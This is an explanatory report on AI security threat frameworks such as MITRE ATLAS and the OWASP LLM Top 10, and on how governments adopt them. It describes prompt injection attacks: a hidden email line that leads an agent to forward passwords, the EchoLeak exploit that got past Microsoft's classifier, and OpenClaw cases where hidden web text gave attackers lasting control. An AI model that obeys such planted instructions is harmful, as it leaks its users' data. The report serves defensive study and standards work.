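# AI security threat frameworks: who writes them and how they enter government standards

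## What are AI security threat frameworks, and who writes them?

An AI security threat framework is a structured list of ways to attack an AI system, often with a defence for each one. Companies use them to decide what to protect and what to test. Governments draw on them when they write guidance, buy software or make law. Two of the best-known authors are the American nonprofits MITRE and OWASP. MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OWASP is a foundation of software-security volunteers that publishes ranked lists of risks. Government agencies and standards bodies also write frameworks, as do vendors, the companies that sell AI models, AI products or AI security products and services.

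Security specialists already had catalogues of attacks on ordinary software, and AI needs its own only for some of its risks. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, argued that AI is in essence software, so existing general standards can reduce some of the risk if someone explains how to apply them. The rest of the risk comes from the way machine learning works. A training procedure derives a model's behaviour from data, so anyone who can alter the data can alter the behaviour. Defences are also less certain than in some older branches of security. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out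 that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers therefore adopt defences that appear to work, and new attacks may defeat them.

### The main attacks

Five attacks make up the core of the subject. In the sense that Vassilev and colleagues give them, they are:

- Data poisoning: an attacker inserts or changes examples in the data from which a model learns, so that the finished model misbehaves, for instance whenever a chosen phrase appears.
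- Model evasion: an attacker makes small changes to an input so that a trained model misreads it, as when a doctored stop sign looks like a speed limit sign to a car's camera.
- Model extraction: an attacker sends a model specially designed queries and works out its structure or its parameters from the answers.
- Direct prompt injection: the user of a system types instructions meant to override those that its designer gave it.
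- Indirect prompt injection: a third party hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, in the hope that the system will carry them out.

The same taxonomy also sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which can be to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, extract private information or, with systems that generate text and images, misuse them. Indirect prompt injection appears under the first three goals. Because one attack can be listed several times, two catalogues can cover the same attacks with different numbers of entries, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how thorough a catalogue is.

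Indirect prompt injection is the hardest of the five to picture, so an email example may help. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, which can read the mailbox, open files and send messages. A stranger sends an employee an ordinary-looking message with a line of invisible text telling the agent to find emails that mention passwords and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the software around the model combines the designer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of every new message into a single input. The weakness is in this step, and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, traces it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. If the model acts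 on the hidden line, it sends the passwords outside the company, and the employee sees only the summary.

Vassilev and colleagues describe this forwarding attack and a version that spreads, in which the hostile message contains instructions for the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, examine a flaw in a deployed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a single crafted email could extract company data without a click from the victim. The attack got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such injections. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft confirmed and mitigated the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

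Changing the model does not remove the problem either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the results of a public contest in red teaming, where people or programs test a system by playing the attacker. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though the number of successes varied sharply between models.

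### Four kinds of document

People in the field use "framework" and "standard" loosely for documents with quite different purposes. It helps to distinguish threat catalogues, control lists, test methods and standards, and to ask what each would contribute to the email assistant's security.

Threat catalogues, such as the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS, describe what attackers do. For the email assistant, the NIST taxonomy has a numbered entry for indirect prompt injection and another for attacks that make a system leak information from the resources connected to it. These entries give a security team a common name for the problem and a description of known variants, but not the likelihood of the attack against its own product.

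A control list sets out what defenders should do. A control is a technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains thirteen principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, each with detailed provisions. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, though the whole Code is voluntary. Under one provision, which is directly relevant to the hostile email, developers and operators shall grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. An assistant meant only to summarise email could then not send any, and the attacker would lose the simplest way of getting the passwords out. Another provision has operators log what the system and its users do, which would at least help investigators after an attack.

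A test method is a procedure for checking whether the defences work. AgentDojo, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, places an agent in a simulated workplace and gives it a legitimate task, such as finding out who else is coming to a meeting. The tester plants a malicious task in the data that the agent will read. If the agent completes the malicious task, the tester records a successful hijack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the version in a UK government library of tests, includes a workspace suite that closely resembles the email assistant example, with 40 user tasks and 14 malicious ones spread over an email client, a calendar and cloud storage.

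A standard differs from the other three in how it is made. ISO/IEC (2021), the two international standards organisations in Geneva, define it in their drafting rules as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use. Under the ISO/IEC procedures, consensus requires a committee to resolve substantial objections. A standard can therefore contain a catalogue, a control list or a test method. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a control list, again with thirteen principles. It is a European Standard because national standards bodies approved it, as Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports. ETSI gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national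 standard. The NIST taxonomy is not a standard in this sense. Six authors wrote it, outsiders commented on a draft and NIST's own editorial board approved it.

However, formal standing does not make a text precise. ISO/IEC define a requirement as something with "objectively verifiable criteria", and much of the writing on AI security falls short of this. The British Code, for example, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but does not specify which attacks or how often. Contestants in the red-teaming competition hijacked agents on all 13 models, so it is hard to see how an email assistant built on one of them could meet that provision if read literally. ETSI leaves checking its own provisions to a separate specification on conformance assessment.

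Standards also sort the documents they cite into two classes, and the difference affects how much weight nonprofit work carries. A normative reference is a document that a user must follow to meet the standard, while an informative reference is only background. The baseline standard's entry for normative references is "Not applicable". Its informative list has 25 items, including the OWASP AI Exchange, the defences in MITRE ATLAS, and papers or tools from Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. ETSI notes that none of them is needed for conformance, so a company can meet the standard without opening ATLAS. The classification does not show how much the drafters relied on these sources, since they may have restated an idea in their own words.

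### The bodies behind the documents

The organisations that write these documents differ in legal form, in who pays for them and in their hold over government.

| Body | Legal form | Main source of money | Power over government |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Agency of the US Department of Commerce | US federal budget | Some of its security standards bind federal agencies; its AI guidance is voluntary |
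| UK AISI (AI Security Institute) | Part of a UK government department | UK public budget | Advises and tests; cannot regulate |
| ENISA | EU agency | EU budget | Advises, and prepares EU certification schemes |
| ISO/IEC | Two associations of national members, based in Switzerland | Members' fees and sales of standards | None, unless a law or contract refers to a standard |
| CEN-CENELEC | Two nonprofit associations, based in Belgium | Members' fees and European public funds | EU law can attach legal effect to their standards |
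| ETSI | French nonprofit association | Members' fees, many from companies, and European public funds | As for CEN-CENELEC |
| MITRE | US nonprofit corporation | US government contracts | None; advises agencies under contract |
| RAND | US nonprofit research organisation | US government contracts, grants and gifts | None; advises agencies under contract |
| OWASP | US nonprofit foundation | Memberships, corporate sponsors and events | None |
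| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | US nonprofit research organisation | Donations | None |
| Cloud Security Alliance | US nonprofit membership organisation | Corporate members, training and certification | None |
| CoSAI (Coalition for Secure AI) | Industry project within the nonprofit OASIS Open | Sponsoring companies | None |
| MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks | Nonprofit consortium | Members' fees | None |
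| Frontier Model Forum | US nonprofit industry association | Fees from large AI developers | None |

Nonprofit status is a weak guide to an organisation's independence. Among the nonprofits, OWASP has volunteers, ETSI has industrial members, and the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that build the most advanced models. MITRE and RAND are also private nonprofits, but they run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for the US government. When a US agency relies on work from MITRE or RAND, the government may have paid for that work.

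Formal standards bodies can adopt texts written elsewhere. Bezombes and colleagues describe two agreements that let CEN adopt ISO standards, and CENELEC adopt IEC standards, as European standards. An international committee's wording can therefore be used in Europe without a second committee redrafting it. ISO and IEC can also publish a consensus already reached by an organisation outside the formal system as a "Publicly Available Specification", a lighter type of document meant for urgent market needs.

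### Five forms of government adoption

With the exception of some NIST standards, nothing that the bodies in the table write binds a government by itself. ISO/IEC put the general rule plainly in their drafting rules: a document imposes no obligation on anyone, though a law or a contract that refers to it can. What counts is what officials do with a text, and that can take five forms. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

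1. Citation. An official document names an outside framework as background. Officials listed OWASP's work under ten of the thirteen principles in the British Code, and MITRE's under five.
2. Commissioned authorship. A government asks or pays outsiders to write an official document, or part of one. The NIST taxonomy shows what shared authorship can look like: of its six authors, two worked at NIST, two at the vendor Cisco, one at Northeastern University and one at UK AISI.
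3. Submission to a standards committee. A government or another author hands over a text as the draft of a future standard, and the committee may then change it. The UK government announced this plan for its Code and the accompanying implementation guide when it published the Code.
4. Copying into an official control catalogue. An agency writes outside material into the general list from which government departments or their contractors select their controls. It may do so through a control overlay, a selection and adaptation of the list for one kind of system, such as AI agents.
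5. Legal effect. A law or regulation attaches a consequence to whether someone follows the document.

The order reflects how hard each document is to ignore, not how much outsiders shaped it. An agency might borrow a catalogue's whole structure but cite it only once, in a footnote. It might also give legal effect to a text that keeps almost none of the nonprofit's original wording.

Legal effect also depends on more than the type of document. In the EU, its main form is the presumption of conformity, which means that whoever follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support a particular law, and the presumption begins only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. Many European Standards have no such link to a law. Estonia's national standards body,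 EVS, put the ETSI baseline into force as an Estonian standard on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations.

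## How does MITRE ATLAS record attacks on AI systems?

In ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), MITRE breaks each attack into steps, files each step under the attacker's goal for that step, and links it to possible defences. MITRE also records cases in which a criminal, or a researcher testing a product, carried out an attack.

### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

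The catalogue began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented it as a way for security analysts to detect and respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. MITRE names 11 partners besides Microsoft and itself. Seven were businesses: Airbus, Bosch, Deep Instinct, IBM, NVIDIA, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Two Six Labs. The others were the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), the introduction to the original project, credits 20 contributors from Microsoft and four from MITRE.

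The partners wanted to describe attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks. Security teams use ATT&CK widely, so their analysts would already know how to read a report of an attack on a model written in the same style. When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, ATLAS had 16 tactics, and MITRE (2021) reported that 14 of them came from ATT&CK.

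The proportion is the same in the newest official data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), where 14 of the 16 tactics reference a counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE has rewritten the descriptions of these tactics for AI. In ATLAS, for example, Defense Evasion means avoiding detection by AI-based security software, such as a malware detector.

The two tactics without a counterpart cover what is specific to machine learning. In AI Model Access, the attacker tries to gain some form of access to the model. An attacker might know the model's internals completely, only use a product that contains it, or control the physical surroundings from which it collects data. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on or crafting inputs that will fool it. An attacker can do some of this work offline, where the defender cannot see it.

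Real attacks mix both kinds of step. In one case in the file, Microsoft's own red team tried to disrupt an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform. The team found a valid account and took data out, as ordinary intruders would, and between those steps used inputs designed to make a model fail. A team defending such a service therefore needs both catalogues. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that MITRE updates ATLAS whenever a new version of ATT&CK appears. MITRE also publishes both in STIX 2.1, a machine-readable format for exchanging information about threats, so that one program can display them together.

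### Five kinds of record and the links between them

The data file contains five kinds of record:

- A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage, such as Initial Access (getting in) or Exfiltration (getting data out).
- A technique is a method of reaching such a goal.
- A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique. LLM Prompt Injection has three: direct, indirect and triggered, the last for instructions that lie dormant until a later event activates them.
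- A mitigation is a defence. Colter and colleagues describe mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology, so an entry recommends a type of measure and no particular product.
- A case study is an account of one attack or test, with its actor, target and date.

MITRE links the entries in these lists to form a framework. A technique "achieves" a tactic, a sub-technique "specializes" a technique, and a mitigation "mitigates" one or more techniques. In the email assistant example from the previous section, the stranger's invisible line is an indirect prompt injection, which achieves Execution. Forwarding the passwords is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which achieves Exfiltration. Some techniques achieve several tactics. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an attacker gets an agent to use its tools, achieves Execution, Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions)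 and Lateral Movement (spreading to other parts of the system).

Published counts of ATLAS techniques differ because people count different things. EC-Council, a training company, gives 170, a figure that seems to include sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November 2025, apparently without them. Comparing the two figures could wrongly suggest that the catalogue had doubled. The table below uses MITRE's release notes for 2021 and September 2025, the latter from *Updates* (2025). Its most recent figures come from a count of the entries in the newest data file, version 2026.07.

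| Record | June 2021 | September 2025 | Version 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | None listed | 26 | At most 37 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | About 57 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are less certain than the others. MITRE numbers its mitigations from 0 to 36, so there are 37 if it skipped no numbers. The case study figure comes from EC-Council and is consistent with MITRE's own numbering, which had reached 51 by February 2026.

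Even so, ATLAS is clearly growing faster than before. MITRE added a net 36 techniques in the four years to September 2025 and another 35 in less than a year after that. Many of the newer entries concern AI agents. The September 2025 release alone added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, which MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Part of the growth comes from dividing attacks more finely. For example, MITRE gave separate entries to poisoning an agent's memory and poisoning a single conversation thread. ATLAS is still much smaller than its parent, the ATT&CK catalogue for company networks, which has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

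### What counts as evidence

ATLAS took over ATT&CK's structure but not its standard of proof. MITRE's *Contribute*, the guide for people who want to add something to ATT&CK, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. A contributor must show that real adversaries have used the method. ATLAS accepts research results and red-team exercises, and since September 2025 each technique has carried one of three maturity labels:

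- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

Case studies have a separate label, "Incident" or "Exercise". Of those numbered 1 to 16, most of which date from the catalogue's first years, 11 are exercises and five are incidents. A rule as strict as ATT&CK's would have excluded any technique known only from those exercises, and ATLAS would have had much less to offer. The looser rule lets defenders learn of an attack before criminals adopt it. However, the same matrix can include both an attack from a laboratory and one from a criminal case, and for its first four years ATLAS had no maturity label on its techniques to distinguish them.

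Some of the incidents MITRE records are serious crimes. Two people in China, for example, defeated a facial recognition check on a government tax system and fraudulently collected $77 million. But an incident does not always involve a criminal. MITRE also uses the label for the exposure of source code and passwords at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, where the people who got in were security researchers. Exercises are not always confined to a closed test environment either. In one, a man extracted a secret key from MathGPT, a public website for solving mathematics questions, and also ran an attack that could have brought the site down.

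Readers cannot always check the evidence either, because four of the same 16 case studies list no outside reference. Two are Microsoft's tests of its own products, one is MITRE's test of a commercial face identification service, and one is a report from the security company McAfee about someone flooding a malware-sharing platform with altered samples. ATT&CK, by contrast, asks contributors for at least one public reference when they report on hacker groups and their software.

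### Who adds entries, and how often

Anyone can propose an entry. MITRE invites case studies and comments on existing techniques and mitigations, and one case study in the September 2025 release came from a user. Companies that want a larger role can join MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research organisation whose Secure AI project extends ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new procedure for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, but mentions no vote by outsiders. MITRE publishes the finished file itself and needs no committee consensus, so ATLAS is quicker to change than a standard.

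The same project moved ATLAS to monthly releases, whereas ATT&CK changes roughly every six months. Earlier ATLAS updates were irregular. MITRE's list shows releases in only three months of 2024, with none between March and October. ATLAS version numbers now give the year and month, as in 2026.07, so readers can tell how old a copy is.

Frequent releases also make ATLAS harder to cite, because MITRE revises existing entries as well as adding new ones. In September 2025, for example, it renamed LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. Readers of a government document that used the old name would no longer find an entry with that title. If an official text takes a year to draft, ATLAS may change a dozen times in the meantime, so readers need to know which version the text cites.

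### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE tried a faster way of working on a live subject. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can make decisions and complete tasks across a user's systems without continuous human supervision. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons that other developers share through an online registry. MITRE (2026) examined four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February and published its findings on 9 February, six days after the last of them:

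- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet and could read stored credentials and take over the agent.
- Researchers placed a poisoned skill on the registry to show that it could run code on the computers of people who installed it.
- A security researcher found a flaw through which a single click on a malicious link could compromise the whole machine.
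- Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used a web page with hidden instructions to bring an agent under lasting remote control.

The HiddenLayer case illustrates several ATLAS tactics. The attacker gains Initial Access when the agent reads the hostile page. Execution follows when the model treats the hidden text as a legitimate instruction and uses a tool that nobody approved. The attack achieves Persistence by leaving instructions that will enter the agent's later prompts, so the compromise outlasts the original visit. The last goal is Command and Control, which lets the attacker send new orders from a remote server. The tactics can help a security team remember to look for what the attack left behind, rather than only block the web page.

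MITRE applied the same method to OpenClaw as a whole and matched its weaknesses to nine tactics. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

| Attacker's goal | Weakness in OpenClaw | Main defences listed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Web results, messages and skills can carry hostile instructions | Guardrails; limits on tool use with untrusted data |
| Execution | The agent follows those instructions | The same; for malicious links, still under investigation |
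| Persistence | Memory does not separate trusted from untrusted sources | Memory hardening; logging; separation of components |
| Privilege Escalation | Commands can run outside the agent's contained environment | Still under investigation |
| Defense Evasion | An attack can switch off the agent's own security features | Still under investigation |
| Credential Access | One agent has very broad access, with no approval step | Narrower permissions |
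| Collection | Data gathering needs no approval | Human approval |
| Exfiltration | The agent's own tools can send data out | Human approval; guardrails; limits on tool use |
| Impact | The agent can destroy data without approval | Human approval; guardrails; narrower permissions |

Few of these weaknesses are ordinary programming errors. A program that reads the web, remembers what it has read and acts on the user's behalf is doing what its developers intended. MITRE argues that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may come from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy, and that security models built for conventional software do not cover this kind of abuse.

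MITRE then drew all the attack paths as a single graph and looked for steps that recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". The common ones were direct and indirect prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Unlike a list of techniques, the graph shows where one defence could interrupt several attacks. For example, if several attack paths begin in different places but all need the agent to run a tool, requiring human approval for risky tool calls interrupts all of them, including paths that start with an unknown flaw. For a defender with a limited budget, these shared steps are a better place to begin than the first entries in an alphabetical list.

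However, "likeliest" is stronger than the analysis supports. Four cases are a small sample, and researchers, not criminals, produced all four, so the graph shows which steps researchers found useful within ten days. MITRE labels supply-chain compromise and exfiltration through an agent's tools as Realized, but it explains that people had used or demonstrated these techniques elsewhere, so the label doesn't prove that criminals had attacked OpenClaw in these ways. MITRE also reports finding seven new techniques, though its table mixes new entries with older ones such as Modify AI Agent Configuration, which had been in ATLAS since September 2025. MITRE had no defence to recommend yet for changes to the agent's configuration, one of the chokepoints. It published within a week, which gave defenders an early but incomplete description of the problem.

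### Secure AI and the sharing of incidents

Companies contribute to ATLAS mainly through the Secure AI project, which began in June 2024. Its first phase produced a few new techniques and mitigations, along with new case studies. One case study, ShadowRay, shows why such attacks need to be recorded. The developers of Ray, software for running AI workloads, disagreed with others about whether a missing authorisation check was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans did not include it. Unknown attackers used the gap for seven months to steal information and computing power, which Colter and colleagues estimate cost users almost $1 billion.

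The second phase was larger. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that 16 organisations had taken part, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens, several banks and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Over this phase the project helped to add or revise:

- more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques
- more than 10 mitigations
- more than 20 case studies.

The project also helped produce the first ATLAS "Rapid Response Report", which appears to be the OpenClaw investigation, and added a filter that lets users sort the matrix by maturity. ATLAS as a whole gained 66 techniques and sub-techniques between September 2025 and version 2026.07. That period does not exactly match the project's, but a large part of the recent growth must have come through this project.

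Beyond the catalogue itself, the participants wrote guidance and code for imitating attacks in a company's own environment, starting with prompt injection against office chatbots. They also helped build a searchable "knowledge graph" of ATLAS, intended to supply an AI agent that answers questions about the catalogue. MITRE's *ATLAS* page on the code-hosting site GitHub now lists that agent.

Case studies depend on someone describing an attack in public, which many victims are unwilling to do. MITRE opened a separate scheme for these victims in the autumn of 2024. Anyone may report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public form (MITRE, 2024). A report covers the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the data with a group of trusted contributors. After receiving a report, MITRE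 considers the sender's organisation for membership of this group but does not guarantee it.

MITRE compares the scheme with two others that it runs, the CVE list and a database in which the aviation industry shares safety information. The CVE list is a public register of software vulnerabilities, run for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The AI scheme is closer to the aviation database because only members receive the data. That restriction may persuade a bank to report an embarrassing failure, but it also prevents outsiders from using the reports to check which attacks in ATLAS are common. Cunningham and Dotter's review of the project does not give the number of reports received.

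### What an entry leaves open

ATLAS is most useful as a shared vocabulary and a source of questions about possible attacks. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends it to teams working out how someone might attack their systems. The consultancy has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. A team building the email assistant could go through the 16 tactics and ask what an attacker might do at each one. The catalogue would not show which of these risks to deal with first.

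MITRE suggests using a technique's maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is in practice, but a technique is labeled Realized after a single known incident. The label therefore doesn't distinguish a technique criminals use every day from one they used once in 2016. An attack that victims don't notice or don't disclose may never receive the label. The number of case studies is no better as a measure of frequency, because it depends on who was looking and what they chose to publish.

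ATLAS also doesn't rate severity. Its case studies have fields for the attacker, the target, the reporter and the date, but not for the loss. Some descriptions give a sum, as with the $77 million tax fraud, and others describe a researcher's test in which nobody lost anything. The same technique can also do very different damage in different products. A prompt injection against an assistant that can only summarise text might produce a misleading summary, whereas against OpenClaw it could give the attacker control of the computer. The severity score for the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw applies to one vulnerability in one product, not to the technique in general.

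A link between a mitigation and a technique also does not show that the defence works. One mitigation in the current file is to attack one's own system under controlled conditions. MITRE links it to dozens of techniques, including every form of prompt injection, but such testing stops no attacks until someone fixes the flaws it finds. MITRE's researchers have met the same problem with ATT&CK. According to the summary of a case study on 144 rules for detecting intruders, which the Center lists beside Sundar's post, matching rules to techniques does not by itself show the rules' depth or quality. Similarly, a company can tick off every ATLAS mitigation for its email assistant and still not know how often a hidden instruction would get through. In the OpenClaw table, MITRE lists six defences against poisoning an agent's memory but gives no figure for how much any of them reduces an attacker's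 chances.

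## How does OWASP choose the risks on its lists?

OWASP's best-known AI documents each list ten risks in order of importance, whereas ATLAS lists 101 techniques without prioritizing them. Until 2026, OWASP ranked the risks on its main list using only the votes of security practitioners. In the newest edition, those votes count for three quarters of the ranking and records of real incidents count for one quarter.

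### Two projects under one name

OWASP's work on AI comes from two separate groups. One of them, the GenAI Security Project, publishes the ranked lists. One list covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the type of model behind chatbots, and the other covers AI agents. The project also publishes testing guides and a directory of commercial security products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reports more than 30,000 members, but this counts LinkedIn members, so it doesn't show how many people write or vote. The project credits hundreds of experts for the 2026 list.

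The other group, the AI Exchange, maintains a guide to threats and controls. OWASP (2026) describes it as a flagship project with more than 300 pages of free, constantly evolving guidance. The guide groups threats by whether the attacker acts through normal use of the model, during its development, or in the running software around it, and then sets out controls. It isn't limited to ten entries, so its editors can add a threat without dropping another or deciding which is worse. One of the project's leaders, Rob van der Veer of the company Software Improvement Group, was lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. According to OWASP, the guide contributes directly to ISO standards and the EU's AI Act through a partnership with standards bodies.

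Someone building the email assistant can start with a Top 10 and search the Exchange as a reference. The choice and order of the ten entries therefore matter more than they would in a longer document, since a hurried team may read no further.

### What moved between 2023 and 2026

The OWASP GenAI Security Project has published three editions of the LLM list. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* is dated 3 August 2026. The order below follows *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article SC Media produced in partnership with the project. The earlier ranks come from *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a comparison by Respan, a company that sells tests for AI agents.

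| Risk, under its 2026 name | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | An input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data leaves through an unauthorised channel | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
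| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or component from outside is faulty or hostile | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or with the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | Requests overload the service, run up its costs or copy the model | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A false but credible answer influences a person or a program | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Instructions and other material meant only for the model leak out | – | 7 | 8 |
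| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An attacker exploits the search system that selects documents for the model | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Two entries from 2023 have no row of their own. The project split Insecure Plugin Design, then seventh, between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. It merged Model Theft, then tenth, into Unbounded Consumption, because an attacker with unlimited queries can use the answers to copy a model.

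Some renamed entries also changed in scope. Misinformation was called Overreliance in 2023 and was about users trusting a model too much. The current entry is about the false output itself, which may pass into another program without any user seeing it. Hidden Context Exposure began in 2025 as System Prompt Leakage, which was about exposure of the designer's standing instructions. It now also covers policy text that the software retrieves for the model and descriptions of the system's tools. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of this and keeping passwords out of it.

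The 2026 editors added no categories. They put instructions hidden in images or audio under Prompt Injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under Improper Output Handling. An entry can therefore grow in scope while falling in rank, as Improper Output Handling did when it dropped to last place. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by the software security company ReversingLabs, attributed the drop to the growing urgency of the risks above it and did not think the risk itself had shrunk.

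Each entry's official identifier also includes its rank, so the same identifier can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A contract or government document that cites LLM06 without a year could mean any of the three. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blogger's overview in Chinese, reports that even OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, nine days after the date on the 2026 edition.

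### Votes, incidents and weights

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most for the first two editions of the list, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared, and that 2026 was the first time the project had enough data to influence which risks were chosen.

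The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to assign each record to a risk. Only 6,639 of the records had enough detail for this. The practitioners' vote kept three quarters of the weight in the ranking, and the records got one quarter. In the project leads' words, "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move a risk up or down a tier where the vote and the records differed sharply.

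The vote and the incident record closely matched on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second. Both also indicated that agents with too much power were causing damage, and Excessive Agency rose three places. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, mainly because practitioners had become more worried about costs. The two sources differed most on Misinformation. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, so it moved up two places to seventh.

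Prompt injection kept first place. Voters ranked it first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports.

An outsider cannot reproduce that result from the 75 to 25 split alone, because the ranking also depends on the scale used to score each risk. Suppose the project had taken a weighted average of each risk's two ranks, with the lowest score winning. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incident record, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both, it would score 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 and take first place. With second place in the vote, it would still win from any position above eighth in the incident record. The project must therefore have used a different scale, such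 as one on which a large lead in the vote counts for more than a single place, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

### Frequency or opinion?

OWASP bases the ranking mostly on expert opinion, with a correction from incident records. The project leads defend prompt injection's place in the ranking by citing a "defense effect". They argue that security teams work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones appear in public databases and the incident count understates the risk.

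This is plausible but hard to test. A high count would also have supported first place, so on this reasoning almost any number of incidents fits the same rank. The explanation also doesn't fit well with what Wilson told ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better models can't explain the low count. The cause might instead be better protection in the software around the models, or victims who didn't notice or report attacks. The count may also depend on how incidents are classified. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw described earlier, a prompt injection exposed company data, and such a case could reasonably count under either of the top two risks.

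Better evidence for ranking prompt injection first comes from outside the incident record. Contestants in CAISI's red-teaming contest succeeded against every model, which shows that the weakness is widespread, though not how often criminals attempt to exploit it. In ReversingLabs's article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains that programmers can send commands and data to a database separately, but not to a language model. Without that separation, he argues, each defence makes a successful injection less likely but cannot rule it out.

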